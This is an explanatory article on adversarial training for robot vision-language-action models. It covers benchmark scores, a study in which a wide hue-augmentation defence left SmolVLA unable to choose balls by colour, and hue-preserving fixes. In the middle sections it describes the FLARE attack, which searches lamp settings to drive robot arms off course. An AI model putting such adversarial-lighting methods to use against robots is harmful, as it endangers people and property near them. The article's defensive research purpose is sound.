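# Adversarial training and lost perception in robot vision-language-action models

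## How robot models see, and what adversarial training does to them

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and an instruction in ordinary words. Given a picture of a table and the sentence "pick up the red ball", it outputs arm movements. Developers usually start with a network that already relates pictures to text and train it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Like other neural networks, these models can fail badly when someone changes the image in a small or unusual way.

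Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure. The developer alters training images to cause errors, keeps the correct answers unchanged, and trains the model until it gives those answers despite the alterations. In effect, the model learns to ignore a certain kind of change. This is useful when the change is a patch of glare, but if a task depends on the change, as with the colour of the ball, the model has lost perception it needs, and its score on a standard test may not change.

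### From camera image to movement

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part design that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder turns each image into numerical features. A large language model, called the language backbone, combines these features with the words of the instruction, and an action head turns the result into movements.

SmolVLA, a small open model from Hugging Face, is a convenient example because its paper, *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025), describes the steps in detail. Suppose the robot has one camera facing the table and another on its wrist. The encoder receives each picture at 512 by 512 pixels and condenses it into 64 tokens. A token is a list of numbers that fills one slot in the language model's input, and each image token covers, very roughly, a square of 64 by 64 pixels. The words "pick up the red ball"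 become a few more tokens, and the positions of the arm's joints become a single one. All of these tokens enter the backbone as one sequence. To use colour at all, the model has to connect the word "red" with the image features of something red somewhere in this process.

The backbone's features then go to the action head, which the developers call the action expert. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in ten small steps towards a movement that fits the features, a technique called flow matching. The output is a chunk of 50 successive commands. In the tests on real arms, the robot carried out the whole chunk before the model received a new image. At 30 commands a second, it moved for more than a second and a half from a single image.

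Developers train robot models mostly by imitation, adjusting the network so that the recorded human movement becomes the most likely output, given the images, the joint positions and the instruction. The objective has no term for colour or shape, so a model learns whichever features help it reproduce the recordings.

Four models recur in research on defences:

- OpenVLA, which *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced, has 7 billion parameters, learned from 970,000 recorded robot episodes, and writes each movement as a string of tokens, much as a language model writes words.
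- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching to output chunks of 50 commands at up to 50 a second, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, explain.
- π0.5 builds on π0 with a wider mix of training data and first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate"; Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had it clean kitchens in homes that were absent from its training data.
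- SmolVLA has only 450 million parameters, few enough to train on a single graphics card.

These four models are older than Google DeepMind's most capable VLA model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented in November 2026. But outside researchers can download and retrain the four, which a study of defences requires.

The developers' choice of which parts to train also limits where a model can lose information. The OpenVLA team trained the whole network, encoder included, after an early comparison in which models with fine-tuned encoders averaged 80.0% success and those with frozen encoders averaged 46.7%. Shukor and colleagues froze SmolVLA's encoder and backbone and trained only the action expert. Training can't remove colour information from a frozen encoder's features, so if a SmolVLA model trained this way stops acting on colour, the cause must be in what the action expert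 takes from those features.

### LIBERO and the success rate

Researchers most often score these models on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each task. Every task has a programmed goal, for example that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. A trial succeeds only if all the goal's conditions are met in the simulator, with no partial credit. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed. Evaluations commonly run 500 trials per suite of tasks.

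Most published results cover four suites of ten tasks each, and the remaining 90 tasks are used mainly for pretraining. The percentage scores below come from a compilation in *PLaW-VLA* (2026), except SmolVLA's, which Shukor and colleagues measured.

| Suite | What differs between tasks | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | where the target bowl stands, with an identical bowl elsewhere | 84.7 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 90 |
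| Object | which object to pick up | 88.4 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 96 |
| Goal | what to do with the same objects in the same layout | 79.2 | 95.8 | 98.0 | 92 |
| Long (LIBERO-10) | objects, layouts and goals, in longer tasks | 53.7 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 71 |

Small gaps between columns mean little. Shukor and colleagues list π0 at 86.0% on average, where the compilation has 94.2%.

Top scores on the benchmark are also close to the maximum. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, a reworked OpenVLA that averages 97.1%, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists another model at 98.6%. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) points out that the trials begin from a fixed set of states, which makes it hard to tell whether a further gain reflects general skill or a closer fit to the demonstrations.

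### The worst case and the random case

These defences address attacks that reach the model through its cameras. An attacker may change the lighting of the workspace, place a printed pattern (an adversarial patch) in the camera's view, or interfere with the sensor so that its signal no longer matches the scene. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, catalogued 58 attack records and found that they cluster on perception and on the interface that issues actions. A physical attack also has to work at the robot's viewing angles and distances. Lighting varies even with no attacker present, as Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) note in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, so a defence against lighting changes would be useful in any ordinary room.

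Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that later work has largely kept:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input such as an image, and y is its correct answer. The pair (x, y) comes from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. δ is a change to the input, and 𝒮 is the perturbation set, which contains the changes the model should withstand. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y.

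The formula reads from the inside out. For each example, the inner step searches 𝒮 for the change that makes the loss largest, as an attacker would. The training step then adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst losses. Mądry and colleagues ran the search by repeatedly nudging the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulling it back into 𝒮 whenever it strayed outside. If the true worst-case loss is low enough on an example, no change in 𝒮 can fool the model there. In practice, training doesn't achieve this for every example. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was right on 46% of images under the strongest attacks they tried.

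Watanabe and colleagues write the same problem for a robot:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi} L\big(f_w(T(x;\phi)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The weights are now w and the model is f_w. T(x; φ) is the camera image x after an adjustment with settings φ, such as brightness and contrast, and Φ is the allowed range of settings. The answer y is the demonstrated movement.

They do not solve it in this form, because they judge the inner maximum "computationally prohibitive" for VLA models. Their training times suggest why. One run of SmolVLA in simulation took about 114 hours on a single graphics card with no search at all. Each step of a search needs another pass forwards and backwards through the network, so ten steps per example would, by a rough count, stretch the run to more than seven weeks. Instead they draw the settings at random, each value in the range being equally likely:

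$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim U(\Phi)}\Big[L\big(f_w(T(x;\phi)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the inputs, although Watanabe and colleagues call their method adversarial training. It reduces the average loss over the alterations instead of the maximum, and the average can be low while the model still fails badly in a few settings. Mądry and colleagues found that the points their search reached had considerably higher loss than random points in the same set. A randomly augmented model therefore has no worst-case guarantee, and findings about true adversarial training may not hold for it.

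Random sampling also tempts researchers to widen the range of changes. Watanabe and colleagues use broad bounds to compensate for the lack of a search, and broader bounds are more likely to include a change that matters to some task.

### Which changes a model should ignore

In all three formulas the input changes while y stays the same. Whoever chooses the perturbation set therefore assumes that none of its changes alters the correct movement. This is true of a shadow across the table, because the ball hasn't moved and the arm should move as before. A model is invariant to a change if its output stays the same when the change is made, and in this case invariance is what the defence is meant to produce.

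Now suppose that a red ball and a blue ball of the same size lie on the table, and an alteration swaps their colours in the image. The instruction still reads "pick up the red ball", but the recorded movement goes to the ball that was originally red and now looks blue. Training therefore penalises the model for following the instruction. After enough such examples, colour in the image no longer predicts the movement, and the model does best by ignoring it. The result is excessive invariance, which means that the output stays the same when a change in the input changes the correct answer. Work on image classifiers has formalised the idea, and a lighting defence has produced the effect in physical robot arms, as a loss of colour perception.

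The same alteration would have done no harm with a single ball on the table, because the arm would not have needed colour to tell which ball to pick up. Whether a perturbation set is safe therefore depends on which tasks the robot will perform, and the developer may not know all of them when training begins.

### Redundant cues

Suppose a robot must go to a red object that is always on the left, with a blue one on the right. A controller that goes to whatever is red and one that goes left regardless of colour will both succeed every time, so the score cannot show whether a model used colour. Position and colour are redundant cues in this test because either is enough to find the object. If the objects are swapped, the controller that goes left always fails. If they are placed at random, it succeeds about half the time, which could be mistaken for ordinary clumsiness in an average over many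 tasks.

LIBERO contains much of this redundancy. Watanabe and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks rarely require a robot to tell identically shaped objects apart by colour alone. In the Spatial suite the two bowls are identical, so colour cannot separate them. Liu and colleagues print a sample scene file for the task of opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it. The bowl always starts inside a square five centimetres wide, and the plate inside another such square 25 centimetres away, so the two never trade places. Some evidence suggests that models rely on this regularity. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* cites a test in which π0, which scored above 90% on standard LIBERO, dropped to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions, while π0.5 still scored 38% on one suite.

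When the training data is redundant, a model can also lose a feature with almost no increase in training loss. For example, if position already predicts the recorded movement, the model can discard colour under augmentation, and nothing in the optimisation pushes it to keep both cues.

This redundancy is easy to break. Shukor and colleagues tested a sorting task on a real arm, in which the red cube goes in the right-hand box and the blue cube in the left. They recorded half of their demonstrations with the colours swapped, so a cube's starting position no longer predicted its destination. SmolVLA scored 70% and π0 45%. These scores don't measure colour recognition alone, because half of the points are for grasping. A robot that picks up both cubes and drops each into the wrong box still scores 50%.

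## A lighting defence that left robot arms unable to choose by colour

SmolVLA sorts red and blue cubes fairly well when colour is the only useful cue in its demonstrations. Watanabe and colleagues trained the same model to withstand adversarial lighting, then gave it a similar choice between two balls. It grasped balls more reliably than the undefended model but picked the wrong colour about half the time. Its results on LIBERO had shown little sign of this problem.

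### The spotlight attack

The team's attack, FLARE, needs only one lamp, which the attacker places in the robot's workspace. The attacker cannot touch the robot, its cameras or the objects, and has no access to the model's weights or training data. The lamp has six settings that stay the same from one trial to the next: the hue, saturation and brightness of its light, its intensity, its height, and the width of its beam.

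A search in simulation finds the settings by trying 300 lamps, the first 50 at random and the rest chosen using the scores of earlier ones. A lamp scores highly if it sends the arm far off course. For each trial, the score is the sum of the gripper's average distance from the path it takes in normal light, twice the distance between the end points of the two paths, and 5 points if the task fails. Each search took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card, depending mostly on the suite.

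Under the lamp found by this search, the undefended SmolVLA failed every trial on all three suites tested (Spatial, Object and Long). In the worst case, the gripper strayed 115.5 cm from its normal path. Even lamps with random settings left success at only 7.8% to 22.4%. OpenVLA was nearly as fragile, and its success on Spatial fell from 84.0% to 1.6%.

### Naive-Aug on LIBERO

Naive-Aug, the defence the team examined, is a form of data augmentation that randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Hue is a position on a colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, so a shift of 180° turns red into cyan. Each of the other four properties is adjusted by a factor, where 1 means no change.

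Watanabe and colleagues started from the default ranges in LeRobot, an open software library for training robots. They widened three of those ranges as far as they could without making the images unreadable.

| Property | LeRobot default | Naive-Aug |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | ±18° | ±180° |
| Saturation | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 4 |
| Brightness | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 3 |
| Contrast | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
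| Sharpness | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Developers also use colour augmentation for reasons unrelated to attacks. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes robot models whose developers randomly changed the colours of training images, and sometimes removed the colour, to help skills learned in simulation carry over to real robots. Naive-Aug is an extreme version of this common practice, with a hue range ten times as wide as the default.

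The table below gives SmolVLA's success rates in per cent. The figures for the three kinds of light come from 500 trials each.

| Suite | Model | Normal light | Random lamps | Optimised lamp | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | undefended | 83.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | defended | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Object | undefended | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Object | defended | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
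| Long | undefended | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long | defended | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

On the Object suite, clean success is practically the same with and without the defence (89.8% and 89.4%), while success under attack rises from 0% to 93.2%. Clean success is 3.6 points lower with the defence on Spatial and 8.2 points lower on Long. The drop on Long is larger than chance would usually produce over 500 trials, but the paper reports only one trained model of each kind, and two training runs can differ by several points through randomness in training alone. A developer who saw these figures would probably accept the defence.

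The attacked scores call for caution because the optimised lamp did no more harm to the defended model than random lamps did, except on Long, where the difference was two points. Perhaps no lamp within the allowed range does this model much harm. The search may instead have run only against the undefended model, in which case an attacker who searched against the defended one might find a worse lamp. Watanabe and colleagues don't make clear which explanation is correct.

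### The greyscale test

To find out whether the defended model still used colour, the team converted the camera images to greyscale during the test and changed nothing else. The defended model did as well in greyscale as in colour, while the undefended model failed almost completely in greyscale (last column of the table). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the undefended model had learned to use colour and the defended one had learned to discard it as noise.

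The test is weaker evidence for this than the difference in numbers suggests. Converting images to greyscale removes colour, but it also makes them unlike anything in the undefended model's training data. The model could fail because the images are unfamiliar, even if it doesn't rely on colour.

The Spatial suite shows that the two effects can occur separately. Its instructions distinguish the two identical bowls by position, yet success fell from above 80% to zero. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes one such task, in which the target is the bowl next to the cookie box. The model may have used colour for something more basic, such as finding a bowl against the table. It may also have failed because grey images were new to it.

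Greyscale images also lower success when a robot doesn't have to choose between objects. *Learning Smooth and Robust Space Robotic Manipulation of Dynamic Target* (2026) tested two controllers for grasping a moving target, using greyscale input that neither had seen in training. Both succeeded much less often, and the area from which they could catch the target shrank. The undefended model's collapse therefore reflects both reliance on colour and unfamiliarity with greyscale images, and the greyscale test can't show how much each contributed.

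The defended model, by contrast, was trained on nearly grey images throughout. Its saturation range began at 0, and PyTorch's documentation for its image function *adjust_saturation* says that a factor of 0 gives a black and white picture. If the factor was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, about one draw in sixteen was below 0.25, which leaves very little colour.

The model's high greyscale score proves that it can do these LIBERO tasks without colour, but not that it ignores colour when colour is there. A model that goes by colour in ordinary images and falls back on shape in grey ones would get the same two scores as a model that never uses colour.

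Watanabe and colleagues also trained SmolVLA with ChromaGuard, a defence that varies saturation just as widely but leaves hue alone, and this model still chose well by colour. They report no greyscale score for it, but it might well pass that test too. If it did, the test would not distinguish a model that cannot see colour from one that can but is able to manage without it. The number of trials in the test is also uncertain, because 500 trials can only give multiples of 0.2%, which rules out both 80.1% and 90.5%.

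### Red and blue balls

A task in which the correct choice depends on colour avoids these problems. The team set one up on a real SO-101, a low-cost tabletop arm, with one camera facing the table and another on the wrist. The lamp stood outside the cameras' view, and each attempt could last up to 15 seconds.

In the control task, the arm had to put a single red ball in a black bin. In the other task, a red ball and a blue ball of identical shape lay on the table, and the instruction named one of them. The team recorded 240 demonstrations of this two-ball task, covering all twelve ways of placing the balls on four fixed positions. If each placement came equally often with both instructions, there were ten demonstrations of every combination, and the model could not use position to work out which ball to take.

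The defence worked with the single ball. The undefended SmolVLA succeeded in 67.5% of clean trials and none under the lamp. The defended model succeeded in 77.5% of clean trials and 67.5% of trials under the lamp. This is the same pattern as on LIBERO.

With two balls, clean success fell from 78.8% without the defence to 48.8% with it. The 95% intervals are about 69% to 86% for the undefended model and 38% to 60% for the defended one, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Both percentages are consistent with 80 trials, but the paper's description of the method mentions 40, and its abstract gives at most 47.5% for the defended model, which is consistent with 40. The team probably ran more trials for the later version and didn't update all of the older text.

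A success rate of 48.8% could have many causes, including a clumsy gripper, but the paper also gives the share of failures in which the arm grasped the wrong colour. For the defended SmolVLA this share was 90.2%. It failed 41 times in 80 trials, and 37 of the 41 were wrong-colour grasps. It delivered the right ball 39 times, so among the 76 trials that show a clear choice it chose correctly in 39, or 51%:

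$$\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{successes}+\text{wrong-colour grasps}}=\frac{39}{39+37}\approx 0.51$$

The same arithmetic works for every model and condition.

| Model | Light | Right ball delivered | Wrong ball grasped | Other failures | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, undefended | normal | 63 | 2 | 15 | 97% |
| SmolVLA, defended | normal | 39 | 37 | 4 | 51% |
| SmolVLA, undefended | attack | 17 | 14 | 49 | 55% |
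| SmolVLA, defended | attack | 30 | 40 | 10 | 43% |
| π0.5, undefended | normal | 38 | 35 | 7 | 52% |
| π0.5, defended | normal | 32 | 38 | 10 | 46% |
| π0.5, undefended | attack | 15 | 23 | 42 | 39% |
| π0.5, defended | attack | 38 | 37 | 5 | 51% |

With the defence, SmolVLA's share of correct choices in normal light fell from 97% to about chance. That share excludes four failed trials in which the arm may have picked the right ball and then dropped it, but counting all four as correct would raise it to only 54%. The 95% interval for the 76 choices is roughly 40% to 62%, so the defended model may still have used colour slightly, but far less than the undefended model did.

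The success rate fell by 30 points, which understates this loss. The defended arm lost nearly all its ability to choose by colour, but it also became better at handling balls, and its failures of other kinds dropped from 15 to 4.

Under attack the effect is larger still. The defended SmolVLA succeeded in 37.5% of attacked trials and the undefended one in 21.3%, but this gain came entirely from grasping. The defended arm picked a ball in at least 70 of the 80 trials, against at least 31 for the undefended arm. In 40 of those 70 trials it picked the wrong ball, and for many jobs delivering the wrong object is worse than delivering nothing.

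An arm could score near 50% without choosing at random. It would be right about half the time if it always went to the nearer ball and the positions were balanced, or if it always took the blue ball. A preference for blue would show that the model still distinguished colours but ignored the colour word. This is unlikely for the defended SmolVLA, because the augmentation had shown it both balls in every hue, leaving no stable colour to prefer. Counts by position and by instruction would show which explanation is right, but Watanabe and colleagues do not report them.

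The team also tried a red and a pink object, with 40 trials per model. The undefended SmolVLA chose correctly in 26 of 39 cases and the defended one in 20 of 35. The defended model again did worse, but the undefended model was already poor at this, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence for the loss therefore comes mainly from one comparison between two trained copies of SmolVLA, using one type of arm and one pair of balls. The comparison is clear, but its intervals measure only variation between trials, not how much the result would change if the team trained both models again.

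### Why π0.5 says little about loss

The team ran the same trials with π0.5, a much larger model, but these could not show a loss of colour choice because even the undefended π0.5 had no measurable ability to choose by colour in this task. It chose correctly in only 38 of 73 cases (52%), and the fall to 46% with the defence is well within chance. The defended π0.5 succeeded in 40.0% of clean trials with two balls, and 79.2% of its failures were wrong-colour grasps. These figures resemble the earlier result, but the errors can't be attributed to the defence.

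What π0.5's near-chance score means depends on why such a strong model did so badly. Watanabe and colleagues suspect the pre-training of the model on which it builds. Other work makes a general blindness to colour unlikely. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that π0.5 went for a yellow lotion bottle when asked for a yellow lemon. In 15 of 18 failures to reach the right object, the robot lifted something that shared an obvious feature with that object, such as colour or shape. The model seems able, at least sometimes, to respond to a colour word without connecting the whole phrase to the right object.

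Another possible cause is that the model makes too little use of the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. On LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 headed for the old target in 86.5% of trials and for the new one in 13.0%. On a real robot, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. A model like this can perceive both objects clearly and still take the wrong one. This explanation only partly fits the ball trials, because Jiang and colleagues tested scenes that had only one target in training, while the ball demonstrations apparently paired each arrangement with both instructions.

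Hardware trouble is a less likely cause. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested π0.5, SmolVLA and two other models on the same type of arm and found that most failures came from unstable movement, such as a slipping grasp or a motion repeated without progress. In the ball trials, by contrast, the undefended π0.5 failed 42 times in normal light, and in 35 of those failures the arm moved well enough but grasped the wrong colour.

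Yu and Qiu also ran into the problem of redundant cues. In their early experiments, robots sometimes completed tasks about an object's attributes by relying on learned movement patterns, without the understanding the tasks were meant to measure.

### How hue rotation makes colour useless

Redundant cues can explain why tests on LIBERO did not reveal that the defended model could not choose by colour. But the ball demonstrations contained no other cue that could replace colour at the start of a movement. The undefended model learned to use colour from those demonstrations, so the augmentation itself must have caused the failure in the ball task.

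Naive-Aug's perturbations include hue shifts that change the correct answer. For example, a 120° shift makes the blue ball look red, but the recorded movement still goes to the ball that was originally red. When shifts are spread evenly over the whole colour circle, the ball that the instruction calls red appears in every hue equally often, so a ball's absolute hue carries no information about whether it is the right one.

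However, colour differences within the image can survive. The adjustment shifts every hue in an image around the colour circle by the same amount, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *adjust_hue*, so red stays 120° further round than blue. If the image keeps enough saturation, a model could in principle compare the two balls and, for "red", choose the one 120° ahead of the other. It could also use something of constant colour in the background to work out how far the hues had shifted.

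The defended SmolVLA evidently did not learn such a rule, or not well enough to use it. This isn't surprising, since a pre-trained model already associates the word "red" with things that look red, while comparing angles on a colour circle is a new and less direct skill. The augmented training images still contained the colour information, but the model failed to learn the harder way of extracting it.

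It is also unclear how many images had their hue changed. By default, LeRobot applies at most three of its five adjustments to each frame, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*. If each adjustment were equally likely, hue would change in 60% of frames. Watanabe and colleagues describe the wider ranges but don't mention the limit of three adjustments. If they kept that limit, absolute colour was still a useful though unreliable cue, and a model that made the best possible use of its training data would still have used it.

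The demonstrations may have made it easier for the model to stop using colour. Once the arm has moved some way towards a ball, the model can identify the target from the arm's joint positions and the wrist camera view. Colour is essential only in the early part of each demonstration, so a model that ignores it makes larger errors on only a small share of the training images. That share was enough for SmolVLA to learn to use colour when hue was reliable, but it may not have been enough when most or all of the hues were wrong. No experiment has tested this explanation on the defended model.

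Image recognition researchers had seen the basic effect earlier. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) reports that removing colour augmentation from training improved accuracy by 12.75% on flower photographs, where colour helps identify the species. The same change worsened results on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects and animals.

The effect of hue augmentation also depends on how far the hues are shifted. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), an ordinary flower classifier trained without hue augmentation worked best near the original hues, and stronger augmentation widened the range of shifts it tolerated. By analogy, LeRobot's default of ±18° may do a robot little harm, since it cannot make a blue ball look red. Watanabe and colleagues tested only ±180° shifts and no shifts, so we don't know at what range in between a robot model stops choosing by colour.

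The ball trials are evidence only about random augmentation. If a model still relied on colour, a worst-case search would often find the shift that makes the wrong ball look like the right one. Training on such images would probably make the model stop using colour sooner than training on random shifts does. Nobody has run this search on these models.

### The frozen encoder

Watanabe and colleagues describe Naive-Aug as "effectively degrading its visual encoder into a purely shape-biased, grayscale processor". This can't be literally true for SmolVLA, because their appendix says they froze the visual encoder and trained the action expert and a small layer that feeds in the joint positions. The encoder's features also contain enough colour information for the task, since the undefended model used the same features and chose correctly in 63 of 65 cases.

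That leaves mainly the action expert, which Shukor and colleagues connected to the frozen backbone through cross-attention. For each step of the planned movement, the expert computes a query and compares it with every image, word and joint token. It then takes in a mixture of their contents, with more weight on the tokens that match best. After training on rotated hues, the queries may no longer give more weight to the image tokens that fit the colour word, or colour may still reach the expert but have no effect on the movement.

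A test of the encoder would miss such a fault. A simple classifier trained to identify each ball as red or blue from the encoder's features should do equally well on the defended and undefended models. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap in undefended models, where simple classifiers could identify the object named in the instruction from the models' internal features with high accuracy, but the robots mostly went for a different object. Finding out whether a model uses a feature requires testing its behaviour in a task that depends on that feature.

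The finding may not apply to models such as OpenVLA, whose developers also trained the encoder. In those models, the augmentation could remove colour from the features themselves. Watanabe and colleagues don't specify whether π0.5's encoder was frozen.

It is also unclear whether the defended SmolVLA lost the ability to choose by colour or never had it. According to the main text, the physical models were fine-tuned from a published SmolVLA checkpoint, whose action expert had already learned from thousands of robot recordings. According to the appendix, the team trained the action expert from scratch. Either way, the damage is confined to the trained parts, mostly the action expert, which has about 100 million of the model's 450 million parameters. Retraining the action expert on images with true hues should restore the ability, although the team does not report trying this on the defended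 model.

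## Defences designed to keep the needed features

If rotating hues made colour useless to the defended SmolVLA, training without the rotation should fix the problem. Watanabe and colleagues did this in ChromaGuard, and the arm they trained with it chose almost perfectly between the red and blue balls, even under the attacker's lamp. They could do this because they already knew which feature was at risk. Image recognition researchers had faced the same problem some years earlier and tried other solutions. In 2026, two teams built training methods for VLA models designed to separate the changes a robot should ignore from those it should act on.

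### ChromaGuard

ChromaGuard differs from Naive-Aug only in leaving hue unchanged. For each training image, it draws saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness factors from the same ranges as Naive-Aug. A red ball may therefore look dark, pale or glaring in these images, but never blue. Training takes about as long as with ordinary augmentation.

Some images still lose nearly all their colour because the saturation factor can be close to zero. The model can't tell the balls apart by colour in those images, but it doesn't learn anything false from them, whereas it does from images with rotated hues.

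The table breaks down the trials with ChromaGuard, using the paper's success rates and shares of wrong-colour failures. Each row covers 80 trials for red and blue, or 40 for red and pink.

| Model and colours | Light | Right object delivered | Wrong object grasped | Other failures | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, red and blue | normal | 76 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| SmolVLA, red and blue | attack | 71 | 2 | 7 | 97% |
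| SmolVLA, red and pink | normal | 33 | 3 | 4 | 92% |
| SmolVLA, red and pink | attack | 29 | 11 | 0 | 73% |
| π0.5, red and blue | normal | 41 | 39 | 0 | 51% |
| π0.5, red and blue | attack | 44 | 33 | 3 | 57% |

With red and blue balls, SmolVLA trained with ChromaGuard succeeded in 95.0% of clean trials and 88.8% of attacked ones, compared with 78.8% and 21.3% without a defence. In normal light, the undefended arm took the wrong ball only twice but failed 15 times for other reasons, so most of the gain there came from steadier handling. With a single ball under the lamp, ChromaGuard and Naive-Aug both scored 67.5%, so keeping hue did not measurably reduce robustness in that test. Watanabe and colleagues report no LIBERO scores for ChromaGuard, so its resistance to the optimised lamp in simulation is unknown.

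Red and pink are harder to separate because they have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard varies. With ChromaGuard, SmolVLA still succeeded in 82.5% of clean trials, and 92% of its choices were correct, compared with 67% for the undefended model, possibly because each adjustment applies to the whole image, so the pink object usually stays paler than the red one beside it. Under the lamp, success was 72.5%, and in all 11 failures the arm took the wrong colour.

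The team also trained five variants of ChromaGuard and ran 40 trials of each on the red and blue balls. Four variants each held one property fixed in addition to hue. The fifth narrowed saturation and brightness to LeRobot's default ranges.

| Variant | Clean success | Attacked success | Correct choices under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% | 97% |
| saturation also fixed | 92.5% | 87.5% | 97% |
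| contrast also fixed | 90.0% | 75.0% | 94% |
| sharpness also fixed | 97.5% | 62.5% | 89% |
| brightness also fixed | 67.5% | 60.0% | 80% |
| narrow ranges | 82.5% | 45.0% | 69% |

No variant took the wrong ball in normal light, so leaving hue unchanged seems to be enough for the robot to still tell red from blue. The wide ranges matter for robustness, and brightness probably matters most. Varying saturation made no visible difference, so a developer whose robot has to tell red from pink might do better to leave saturation unchanged too, although the team did not try that variant on the pink object.

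Success under attack fell by 26 points when sharpness stayed fixed, which is odd because a lamp has little effect on sharpness. The gap is too large to be chance variation between trials, but it could be due to chance in training, since the paper gives results for only one model per variant. The order of the middle rows is unreliable for the same reason.

### What fixing hue leaves open

ChromaGuard did little for π0.5's clean success, which was 51.3% with it and 47.5% without a defence. Success under attack rose much more, from 18.8% to 55.0%, but the table shows that this came from better grasping. In normal light, the arm picked up a ball in all 80 trials and chose the right one about half the time. Preserving colour in the images can't make a model use colour if it wasn't already doing so.

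Coloured light is a more basic difficulty because it shifts apparent hue, and ChromaGuard's training images never contain such a shift. A white cup, for example, looks red under a red lamp. In the physical trials, SmolVLA coped with attacks that used a red, green or blue lamp, possibly partly because the cameras' automatic white balance corrected some of the colour cast. Red and blue are also far apart on the colour circle. The wrong choices between red and pink under the lamp suggest that the margin is smaller for similar colours, and such errors might be more common with fixed white balance.

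The method also moves the original problem to other features. ChromaGuard multiplies brightness by a factor between 0.2 and 3, which is harmless for coloured balls but could hide whether an indicator light is on. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), a workshop paper on robot imitation, argues more generally that which visual information is needed depends on the task and the robot's state. Keeping hue fixed is the right choice only if the designer knows that the robot will have to tell colours apart.

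### Earlier repairs in image pretraining

Researchers who pretrain image encoders encountered the loss of needed features before robotics researchers did. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same unlabelled photograph. The standard alterations include colour jitter, which changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and sometimes conversion to grey. The network can match such copies more easily if its features leave out colour.

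*Planckian Jitter* replaced these arbitrary changes with the colours that natural light can take. The method first draws a temperature T between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, which covers light from yellowish to bluish. Planck's law then gives the spectrum of an ideal glowing body at that temperature:

$$\sigma_T(\lambda)=\frac{2\pi hc^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/(kT\lambda)}-1\right)}$$

Here σ is the strength of the light at wavelength λ, and h, c and k are physical constants. The method converts the spectrum into red, green and blue values, multiplies the picture's three colour channels by them, and then alters brightness and contrast. Hues can shift only as they would under a different light source.

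The researchers pretrained encoders on CIFAR-100 and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features. The table shows each classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on 32×32-pixel images.

| Colour changes in pretraining | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| standard jitter | 59.93 | 30.00 |
| standard jitter without greyscale | 41.96 | 36.96 |
| none | 41.93 | 36.47 |
| brightness and contrast only | 31.78 | 41.96 |
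| Planckian Jitter | 47.31 | 42.75 |
| features of the standard and Planckian encoders together | 63.54 | 51.66 |

Planckian Jitter scored 12.75 points higher than standard jitter on flowers, and removing colour changes altogether gave only about half of that gain. Changing only brightness and contrast came within a point of the full method, so most of the gain does not require simulating light. On CIFAR-100, where colour matters less, Planckian Jitter lowered the score by more than 12 points. The researchers attribute this to weaker shape and texture features, because strong colour changes force a network to match copies of an image by shape.

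The result on flowers reversed with larger images (224 by 224 pixels) and encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Standard jitter reached 93.16% and Planckian Jitter 90.29%. The researchers suspect that images this size show enough shape and texture to identify the flowers without colour. An encoder can therefore lose colour and still score well on a test that seems to depend on it.

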